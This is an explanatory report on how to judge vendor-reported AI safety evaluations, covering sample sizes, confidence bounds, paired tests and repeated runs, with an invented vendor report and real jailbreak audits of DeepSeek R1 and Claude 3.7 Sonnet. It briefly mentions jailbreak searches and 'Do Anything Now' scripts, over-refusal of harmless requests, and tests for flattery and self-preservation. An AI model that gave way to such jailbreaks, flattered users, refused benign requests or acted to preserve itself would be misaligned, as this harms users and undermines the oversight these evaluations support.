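# Evaluating vendor-reported AI safety results: sample sizes, metric validity and self-run cross-model tests

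## What a cross-model safety report claims

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The best-known ones are commercial products, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini. A safety evaluation tests how a model behaves when a person asks it for something harmful, or when a careless answer could hurt someone. The tester sends the model a set of prompts, decides which replies are acceptable, and counts them.

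Much of the published evidence of this sort comes from vendors, meaning companies that report safety results for something they sell, whether their own model or a product that customers add to other companies' models. Public guidance on this testing is new. Consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 notice introducing the first draft of guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do. The subjects it leaves out include adversarial testing of safeguards, measuring how likely a model is to behave in a given way, and interpreting results, all of which a reader of a vendor's safety report needs help with.

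### Three kinds of report

A lab (a company that trains models) usually publishes safety results with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic did most of the testing in-house. Safety comparisons in these reports are mostly with the lab's own older models. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the evidence is a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

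A lab may also compare its models with a rival's, either by copying the rival's published figures or by running the test on the rival's model itself. The two methods are not equivalent, because a copied figure depends on the prompts, settings and grading used by whoever produced it. Anthropic's figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards, and in some cases from its own tests. In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports on Anthropic's tests, which covered flattery of users, self-preservation and help with misuse, among other things.

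A safety layer is a prompt, filter or other product added to an existing model to make its behaviour safer. Its vendor did not train the models in the test, but rents access to them. The vendor gives each model the same prompts with and without the layer, and reports the difference. Each side of that comparison is called an arm. In a cross-model test, the vendor runs the same test on several models, usually from different companies. Testing several models has a commercial purpose as well as a scientific one, since customers may use any of them or switch between them.

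The important result in such a test is the change within each model. Rankings compare safety between models, which is a separate matter. For example, *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) ranks 20 commercial models, which scored between 52.4% and 86.2% on a testing platform from the company Aymara.

### From scenarios to a headline

A scenario is one test item, either a prompt or a scripted situation that unfolds over several messages. A run is one complete pass through the scenarios. Other sources use different terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for the item and "trial" for one attempt at it, while NAAIMES uses "test item" and "trial".

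Each run produces one response per scenario, which a grader then judges. The grader can be a person, a rule in code such as a search for certain words, or another language model working from written criteria. Model graders are popular because they can handle free text and cost far less than experts. They can also give different verdicts on the same text, and Anthropic advises testers to calibrate them against human judgement. The tester decides how strict the grading should be. In its system card, Anthropic deliberately grades replies to harmful requests conservatively, so the replies it counts as failures include some that discouraged illegal drug use but went into procedural detail.

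A real test small enough to follow from end to end is SimpleAudit, which Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, validated on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. One language model plays the user and presses the model under test over several turns. Another then reads the conversation and gives it a severity grade $s$, from 0 for the worst failure to 4 for the safest outcome. With $N$ scenarios the score is

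$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

so that a model with top grades throughout gets 100. Gautam and colleagues report the critical rate separately. This is the share of scenarios with a grade of 0, and an average can hide it. With eight scenarios, seven perfect grades and one catastrophe give a score of 87.5, and so do four perfect grades and four grades of 3.

A tester may instead collect several sub-scores, for example one for declining dangerous requests and another for pointing a user in distress towards help, and merge them into a composite score:

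$$C = w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + \dots + w_kS_k, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k = 1$$

The tester chooses the weights $w$. To assess a safety layer, it takes each model's composite score with the layer, subtracts the score without it, and summarizes the results in a sentence. A customer who reads only that sentence doesn't see the decisions the tester made earlier.

### Why one model gives different answers to the same prompt

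At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software around the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One unusual draw near the start can change the rest of the reply. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should remove the randomness.

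A model run at temperature zero often gives different replies to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the replies diverged further after that.

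The replies differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. When the engineers forced the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. A vendor that tests other companies' models over the internet can't control the batch size or the order of the additions.

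A model's decision to refuse or help with a harmful prompt can vary between attempts, so a single response is only one draw from a range of possible responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, across several temperatures and random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws). A language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Some of that variation is noise in the grading. The models were also small, and the share could well be different for the large commercial models that vendors usually test.

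### An invented report

The following example is invented, but it resembles reports that buyers of AI products will have seen. A vendor tests its safety layer on five commercial models, A to E. It writes eight scenarios and runs each one three times in each of two arms, which gives 24 responses per arm for each model and 240 in all. A language model grades the responses on four sub-scores, which the vendor combines, using its own weights, into a composite from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. The gains, in points on that scale, are as follows.

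| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with the layer minus composite without it | +3 | +16 | +8 | +1 | +12 | +8 |

The invented report is headlined "consistent safety gains across five leading models". Further down, the vendor notes that none of model C's 24 responses with the layer was a critical failure (a response in the grader's worst category).

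The invented vendor's test is not obviously careless. It had a comparison arm, repeated runs and more than one model, and the arithmetic is correct. Gautam and colleagues also used eight scenarios, although they ran theirs ten times. The problem is that the headline claims more than the table supports.

### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from medicine. Researchers randomly assign patients to standard care or a new treatment. Three years later, 40% of the standard-care group and 65% of the treatment group are alive. The claim that survival was higher in the treatment group is descriptive. It concerns only those patients, and nobody can reasonably dispute it.

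The claim that other patients would see the same advantage is inferential. The two percentages are now estimates of survival rates across the whole population of patients, which nobody has observed, and chance alone can make two estimates differ. The claim that the treatment is superior is evaluative. It depends on the inference and also on whether three-year survival is the right measure, since side effects, cost and access may matter as well.

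The same division applies to a safety layer. For a model $m$, let $\theta_m^{1}$ be the average composite the model would get with the layer, taken over all the situations that the vendor's claim is about and all the replies the model might give in them. Let $\theta_m^{0}$ be the same average without the layer. The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is

$$\delta_m = \theta_m^{1} - \theta_m^{0}$$

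The vendor has only an estimate of $\delta_m$, written $\hat{\delta}_m$, which in the invented report is the difference between two composites built from 24 responses each. The headline combines three claims. The descriptive claim is that $\hat{\delta}_A = 3$, $\hat{\delta}_B = 16$ and so on, which the table establishes. The inferential claim is that the differences would recur, meaning that $\delta_m$ is above zero for these five models, and perhaps for models the vendor did not test. The evaluative claim is that a product with a positive $\delta_m$ is safer. The word "consistent" implies the inferential claim, and the word "safety" implies the evaluative claim without any argument for it.

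Different evidence bears on each claim, so it helps to assess them separately. More scenarios and more runs can strengthen the inference, but they can't fix a badly chosen measure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding patients wouldn't make that comparison valid, and some published comparisons of attack success rates (the share of harmful goals that a set of attacks achieved) have much the same defect.

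Safety layers can have side effects, most obviously over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests. A layer that made a model refuse everything would score very well on a test made up only of harmful prompts. Anthropic reports both effects for the system prompt, the standing instructions that its claude.ai site places before the user's message. With those instructions, Fable 5.1's share of harmless responses to harmful requests rises from 94.67% to 99.53%, while its refusals of benign requests rise from zero to 0.34%. That looks like a good trade-off, but readers can only judge it because Anthropic published both figures.

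Gautam and colleagues specify which conclusions their scores support. If the scenarios, grader and settings all stay fixed, a SimpleAudit result can show which of two models did better, in which categories they differ, and how their rates of critical failure compare. It cannot show that a model is safe in general, that the scenarios cover every hazard, or that the model is fit to deploy. If the grader changes, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

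The vendor in the invented report makes no such statement, so the reader has to work out what its results support. Some of the questions are about chance. How high could model C's true rate of critical failure be if none of its 24 responses contained one? Do three runs of the same eight scenarios count as 24 separate observations, or closer to eight? Would model D still show a gain if the vendor repeated the test, given that it gained only one point?

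Other questions concern the measure. The vendor wrote the eight scenarios, which may not closely resemble what users type, and it may have adjusted its layer with those scenarios in mind. People who read the 240 responses might not agree with the grader. The layer might also earn better grades by changing the tone of the replies while leaving the content as harmful as before. The mean gain of eight points could shrink or grow under another set of weights.

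The vendor chose the five models it tested. All five gains are positive, but they range from 1 to 16 and come from the same scenarios, grader and weights, so it is unclear how much the fifth result adds to the other four. It is also unclear whether the vendor tested a sixth model and left it out, or whether it would have published a mean gain of zero. Someone with no stake in the product may not be able to rerun the test from the vendor's disclosures alone and get a similar answer.

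## What a low failure count proves at a given sample size

The invented vendor reports that model C, with the safety layer, had no critical failures in 24 responses. A model that never fails critically would produce that result, but so would a model that fails critically in one of every twenty responses, about 29% of the time. Zero observed failures is therefore consistent with a range of true failure rates, and the width of that range depends mostly on how many responses the tester collected.

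### The bound from zero failures

Suppose that every response fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. One response passes with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. By convention, the tester rules out any rate at which a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

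$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which is} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If model C had no critical failures in 24 tests, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that its critical failure rate is below 11.7%. This is a much weaker claim than most readers would take from "none of 24".

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives 12.5% for 24 clean responses, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000.

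Even the 12% bound is too low, because it assumes 24 independent responses. Model C's responses came from eight scenarios run three times each, and repeated answers to one prompt tend to agree. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is measured on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population of similar questions. The zero-failure bound applies to that larger population, but only to situations like the eight the vendor wrote, so it doesn't cover users who send other kinds of prompts.

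Some recent work does report a result with no failures as an upper limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, describes a check of 20 components that produced no false alarms. It reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate and compares this with a tolerance of 20% chosen in advance.

### Exact intervals when there are some failures

The usual method for a test with a few failures is the Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934. For $k$ failures in $n$ responses, the 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, where

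$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

and $X$ is the number of failures in $n$ independent responses. If the true rate were below $p_L$, seeing as many as $k$ failures would be a surprise, and if it were above $p_U$, seeing as few as $k$ would be. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves and not a bell-curve approximation.

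With no failures, $p_L$ is zero and $p_U$ is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, which is 14.2% for model C. This is higher than the one-sided bound of 11.7% because the two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the one-sided bound allows the full 5% at the upper end. Both are legitimate, but a report should state which one it uses.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the observed rate $\hat{p}$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. It breaks down when a test records no failures, which is the result safety vendors like to advertise. Both $\hat{p}$ and the square root are then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and counted how often the intervals contained them. At 100 questions, intervals with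 a nominal 95% confidence level contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse.

Bowyer and colleagues find the Clopper-Pearson interval safe but wider than necessary, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For 0 failures in 24 responses, the upper limit is 14.2% with Clopper-Pearson, 13.8% with Wilson and 13.7% with the Bayesian interval, so a vendor can't make up for a test this small by changing the method.

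### Two tests from early 2025

In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. For each prompt, a program searched for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards. It succeeded on all 50, as Fortune (2025) also reported.

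A few weeks later, the London firm Holistic AI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 37 jailbreak prompts, including well-known scripts such as "Do Anything Now". According to Holistic AI's *Jailbreaking & Red Teaming Audit of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, the model blocked all of them. Lazzaro (2025) reported the same count under the headline *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* and quoted the audit's description of "flawless adversarial resistance". Holistic AI also ran the test on DeepSeek R1, and its *Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit Library* lists a result for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

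| Test | Model | Failures | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 92.9% to 100% |
| Holistic AI | DeepSeek R1 | 25 of 37 | 50.2% to 82.0% |
| Holistic AI | GPT-4.5 | 1 of 37 | 0.1% to 14.2% |
| Holistic AI | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 37 | 0% to 9.5% |

Fifty failures out of 50 put the failure rate above 92.9%, and 50 passes would have put it below 7.1%. Showing that a model is safe takes a larger sample than showing that it is unsafe. A model that fails on half of all attacks is plainly unsafe, and even five failures out of five would put the rate above 47.8%. Calling a model safe requires a rate close to zero, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is compatible with failing on 9% of such prompts. Cisco's 50 prompts were therefore ample for its conclusion, but Holistic AI's 37 were far too few to support "flawless".

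The ranking at the top is weaker still. GPT-4.5 scored 97.3% where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100%, and the whole difference is one prompt.

These intervals account only for chance. The intervals in the two DeepSeek R1 rows don't overlap, although the model is nominally the same. Cisco's program searched until it found an attack that worked, while Holistic AI used a fixed list, so the two rates describe different attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse in a test by another security vendor. Lakera's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report* gives it a risk score of 31.54 out of 100, where zero would mean it had resisted every attack.

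Holistic AI also reported no unsafe responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a larger set of 237 prompts, but some of those prompts may have been benign. In the matching test of GPT-4.5, the 237 consisted of the 37 jailbreak prompts, 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, according to Axios' *Testing GPT-4.5's security* (2025). If Claude's set had the same mix, only 137 prompts invited harm, and the upper limit is 2.7% instead of the 1.5% that 237 would give.

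The denominator also affects the comparison between models. Lazzaro reports DeepSeek R1's 11% unsafe rate as if it came from the 200 additional prompts, but the count is 27 of 237 and probably includes the 25 jailbreak failures. If so, R1 gave two unsafe responses to the 200 additional prompts, compared with five for OpenAI's o1, which blocked every jailbreak.

### How far a clean result should move a reader

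An upper bound gives the range of failure rates that remain possible, but not how much a clean result should increase a reader's trust in the model. Kaur (2026) calculates that increase in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur is at the research arm of APIsec, a security vendor, but claims no new mathematics, and anyone can check the formulas with a calculator. The paper traces the zero-failure bound to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

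Take two hypotheses about a model. On the worse one its harm rate is $p_u$, and on the better one the rate is half that, $p_s = p_u/2$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result on the worse hypothesis divided by its probability on the better one:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the worse hypothesis by $\Lambda_0$ gives its posterior odds. A value near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a value near 0 nearly rules the worse hypothesis out.

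If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful prompts, the result is strong evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one. The upper bound on the model's failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A reader who began at even odds between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would still give the higher rate a 44% chance, because the likelihood ratio is 0.77. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07 and the higher rate's chance would fall to about 7%.

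Kaur rearranges the formulas to find how many prompts a test needs. For a model with harm rate $p$ to have at most a 5% chance of passing with no failures, the tester needs $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ prompts, which is the rule of three solved for $n$. Shifting the odds between the two hypotheses requires a different number of prompts.

| What a clean result achieves | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
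|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the worse hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Holds the chance of a false pass below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts them a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses the left-hand column to defend safety benchmarks against some critics' conclusion that they are close to worthless, which Kaur considers an overcorrection. For a harm that shows up in 1% of responses, 299 prompts are enough to hold the chance of a false pass below 5%, and seven of the eight public test suites in the paper have at least that many. AdvBench has enough to cut that chance tenfold. For a harm that shows up in 0.1% of responses, staying below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight suites has that many. A test as small as Holistic AI's, with 37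 prompts, is inadequate even for the more common harm, because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass it without a failure 69% of the time.

The defence has limits. Kaur assumes the harm rates, because published estimates for leading models are sparse, and treats the prompts as independent, although prompts written from shared templates are not. A vendor who cites the 299-prompt figure should also explain why the harm would occur as often as once in a hundred prompts.

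Kaur then compares a clean sheet with a single failure. People often assume that one failure always outweighs any number of passes. Between Kaur's two hypotheses, both of which allow some failures, that holds only below a crossing rate of about

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n}$$

which for 520 prompts is 0.13%. At a harm rate of 0.01%, one failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean sheet, because neither hypothesis predicts a failure in a test of this size and the worse one makes it twice as likely. At 1% the order reverses. The worse hypothesis then predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so a clean sheet is a real surprise, and even a single failure counts in the model's favour. For a test of 24 responses like model C's, the crossing rate is about 2.9%. For any critical harm rarer than that, one failure would have told the buyer more than the clean result did.

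Whether a model can ever produce a certain output is a separate question from how often it does. One reproduced failure is almost conclusive evidence that it can, while a test with no failures, at any feasible sample size, is very little evidence that it can't. Kaur warns against mixing the two questions because doing so makes a single failure look like much stronger evidence than it is in a comparison of rates.

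Adding prompts helps little with the rarest harms. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur suggests using attacks that better distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. For example, an expert campaign might break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign failed to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe would fall ninefold. The same reduction would take roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure at a harm rate of 0.1%. These percentages are hypothetical, and measuring the real ones would require trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the expert sends, because each message builds on the last.

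### Detecting a difference between two arms

A safety layer's vendor claims an improvement, and that takes more data than a bound on one rate. Let $p_1$ be the failure rate without the layer and $p_2$ the rate with it, and suppose that the two arms use separate sets of prompts. The number of prompts needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

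Here $\alpha$ is the chance of announcing an improvement that doesn't exist, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting one that does. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18. A fall from 1% to 0.5% then needs

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.0099 + 0.004975)}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}679$$

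prompts per arm, or 4,670 for a two-sided test. The denominator is the expensive part, because halving the difference quadruples its contribution. Kaur simulated the same comparison at the sizes of existing suites. With AdvBench's 520 prompts the power is 22.6%, so a layer that really halved the failure rate would go undetected more than three times in four. The same suite is large enough to bound a single model's rate below 1%, which is why a vendor may have good evidence that a model rarely fails and poor evidence that its product is the reason.

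NAAIMES recommends a power analysis when evaluators select a test, before seeing any results. For the invented report, this would have shown that the vendor could reliably detect only a large improvement. With 24 independent responses per arm, a 50% failure rate would have to fall to about 18% for the vendor to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

In *PresenceBench* (2026), people rated the safety of language models' responses with and without an added policy for adapting to the user's state. There were 6 failures in 72 cases with the policy and 1 without it. Despite the sixfold difference, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, which includes zero. *PresenceBench* does not claim that the policy harms safety and treats the counts as a hypothesis for later work. If the counts had been reversed, a vendor could easily have advertised them as an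 83% reduction in failures.

### The same prompts in both arms

The formula above wastes information when both arms answer the same prompts, as they do in most tests of a safety layer. Some prompts are hard for any model, and others hardly ever cause a failure. If the tester compares the arms prompt by prompt, much of that variation cancels out. The method is old in statistics, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, recommends it for comparing language models that answer the same questions. Let $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ be the standard deviations of the two arms' scores on the same $n$ questions, and $\rho$ the correlation between those scores. The variance of the estimated difference is then

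$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

The correlation is positive when the arms tend to fail on the same prompts. If the scores vary equally in both arms and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance without extra prompts. Detecting small differences still takes a lot of data. In one of Miller's examples, where the difference on a single question has a variance of 1/9, detecting a gap of three percentage points takes 969 questions. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test.

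McNemar's test, from 1947, applies when each prompt either passes or fails. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that fail only without the layer, and $c$ the number that fail only with it. The test excludes prompts with the same outcome in both arms, since they can't show which arm is better. If the layer had no effect, each of the remaining $b + c$ prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that $b + c$ fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts.

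Applied to Holistic AI's data, the test separates some models but not others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 25 prompts that DeepSeek R1 failed, and the reverse never happened. If each of those 25 prompts were a fair coin toss, all of them would favour the same model about six times in 100 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 differed on only one prompt, assuming both were given the same 37. The test can't separate them, because a single toss always favours one model or the other.

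The number of discordant prompts also determines how small a difference the test can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which examines AI systems that answer questions about videos, gives the smallest difference detectable with 80% power as roughly

$$(1.960 + 0.842)\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{n}}$$

where $p_{\text{disc}}$ is the share of prompts on which the arms disagree. With 600 prompts and 5% disagreement this is 2.6 percentage points, and with 20% disagreement it is 5.1. That favours safety layers, because both arms use the same underlying model and should agree on most prompts. In the best case, where the layer cures half the failures and causes no new ones, detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 1,230 prompts, each used in both arms, instead of 3,679 separate ones per arm. An exact test needs somewhat more.

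*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing cut the required number of prompts by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few prompts to detect a gap of the published size with 80% power. Kotawala treats Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, although Miller derives it for paired data. The paper also found that three of the five power calculators and formulas it examined give half the correct sample size if the user takes the result for one arm and then applies the usual discount for pairing.

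Some safety comparisons also use paired tests. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a paper by a Microsoft team, compares six models on the same 600 prompts by how often the reply was more harmful than the prompt. The rate was 9.7% for grok-4 and 7.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. An exact McNemar test, corrected for the number of comparisons, did not establish a difference between these two models, but grok-4's rate was clearly higher than those of the other four.

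*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free package that computes Clopper-Pearson intervals and power from a table of results by prompt, and switches to the exact McNemar test when there are fewer than 25 discordant prompts. A vendor has that table, but a reader who sees only the averages can't run the McNemar test. Chandrahas had only the published totals for nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, so he had to use a weaker unpaired test, which left three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models unresolved.

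Suppose each of the eight scenarios in the invented report yields one pass or fail per arm. To meet the usual 5% threshold on the exact test, the layer would have to fix at least six scenarios and make none worse. Five improvements and no setbacks would not be enough, because that result would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, counting both directions. Graded scores allow a finer comparison, based on the eight differences between the arms, but the invented vendor published only the averages.

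## How many repeated runs a safety score needs

Repeating a scenario shows how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, but not how the model would handle a new scenario. The invented vendor's three runs of eight scenarios therefore probably provide less information than one run of 24 different scenarios would.

### What a second run adds

Suppose a test has $N$ scenarios and the tester runs each one $m$ times. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance between scenarios, meaning how far their true average scores lie apart, and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs of the same scenario. The variance of the overall average is then

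$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{Nm}$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term. A thousand runs would measure the model's performance on each of the eight scenarios very precisely, but would not establish how typical those scenarios are.

The correlation between two runs of the same scenario is $\rho = \sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2)$. It is 1 if repeated runs always agree and 0 if one run's outcome is no guide to the next. The average of $Nm$ correlated responses has a larger variance than the average of $Nm$ independent ones, by a factor called the design effect:

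$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. With three runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so model C's 24 responses are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The upper bound on its critical failure rate rises from 11.7%, which assumed 24 independent responses, to roughly 22%.

| Runs of the eight scenarios | Responses | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.5 | 95% upper bound after no failures |
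|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 31% |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 22% |
| 10 | 80 | 14.5 | 19% |
| 100 | 800 | 15.8 | 17% |

The effective sample size never exceeds $N/\rho$, which is 16 here, no matter how many runs the vendor adds. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to language models that grade one item many times. On one of its datasets, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

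The 22% bound is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and here it is applied to a result with no failures. If the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution (a standard model for rates that differ between items) with the same correlation, the bound is 19%. The correlation of 0.5 is assumed, because 24 identical outcomes contain no variation from which to estimate it.

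Measured correlations are mostly higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which edit files and run programs, on 212 tasks that each contained a safety risk. They ran every task four times with each of 11 models and checked automatically whether the agent had done the specified harm. Their counts imply a correlation between runs of 0.55 to 0.87, depending on the model. At 0.87, model C's 24 responses would be equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the bound would be 29%.

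### How much a small test varies between runs

Scores still vary between runs when both arms use the same scenarios. Gautam and colleagues measured that variation in their ten runs of SimpleAudit's eight scenarios. For models with their safety training intact, the average gap between a single run's score and the ten-run score was 8.3 points. The gap fell to 0.9 points for averages of nine runs. Scores settled faster for copies of the same models without their refusal behaviour, with a gap below two points from three runs onwards.

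The 0.9 is much less reassuring than it looks, because the nine runs come from the same ten that supply the reference score. Leaving one run out moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run mean, so a distance of 8.3 becomes a gap of 0.9. The gap would shrink by the same factor in any test, however noisy. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which measures how often AI search engines mention particular brands, also cautions that nine runs drawn from ten understate the error of independent new runs.

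The standard deviation between runs is a better guide. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so an average error of 8.3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.4. The average of ten new runs would have a standard error of $10.4/\sqrt{10}$, or 3.3 points.

Gautam and colleagues also ran a longer test of 36 scenarios, again ten times, on models that a Norwegian public agency might consider. The two largest versions of one model, Borealis, scored 42.3 and 43.7, with standard deviations between runs of 4.4 and 5.0 points. The 1.4-point difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so even ten runs of 36 scenarios don't show that the larger version is safer.

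### The invented report's gains

Suppose the invented vendor's composite varies as much between runs as SimpleAudit's score. Each arm's result is an average of three runs, so the difference between the arms has a standard error of

$$10.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}} \approx 8.5$$

Model C gained 8 points, which is less than one standard error. The 95% interval runs from about −9 to +25, so chance could easily have produced the gain. Even model B's 16-point gain falls just short of the 16.6 points needed for the interval to exclude zero. If the layer really added 8 points to a model's score, a test of this size would detect the improvement only about one time in six.

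To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\Delta$ points in a two-sided 5% test, the vendor needs

$$m = \frac{2\,(1.960+0.842)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per arm. With $\sigma = 10.4$ and $\Delta = 8$ that is about 27 runs, or 432 responses per model over both arms. For model A's gain of 3 points it is 189 runs per arm, by which stage the vendor would do better to write more scenarios.

These figures assume normal errors, independent runs and equal noise in the two arms. The biggest assumption is that noise measured in one test carries over to another. The size of SimpleAudit's noise is also uncertain. The main text presents the 8.3 points as the deviation of the whole score, but an appendix describes it as the deviation of individual scenarios. If the appendix is right, the average over eight scenarios would vary by only about 3.7 points.

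Other data suggest a higher figure. The standard deviations from the 36-scenario test, rescaled to eight scenarios, are 9.3 and 10.6 points. Feng and colleagues' counts imply that a score based on eight of their tasks would vary by 6.3 to 10.1 points between runs, depending on the model.

| Assumed standard deviation between runs | Basis | Standard error of the difference, three runs per arm | Runs per arm to detect 8 points |
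|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Gautam and colleagues, if 8.3 is the deviation of single scenarios | 3.0 | 4 |
| 6.3 | Feng and colleagues, least variable model | 5.1 | 10 |
| 10.4 | Gautam and colleagues, if 8.3 is the deviation of the whole score | 8.5 | 27 |

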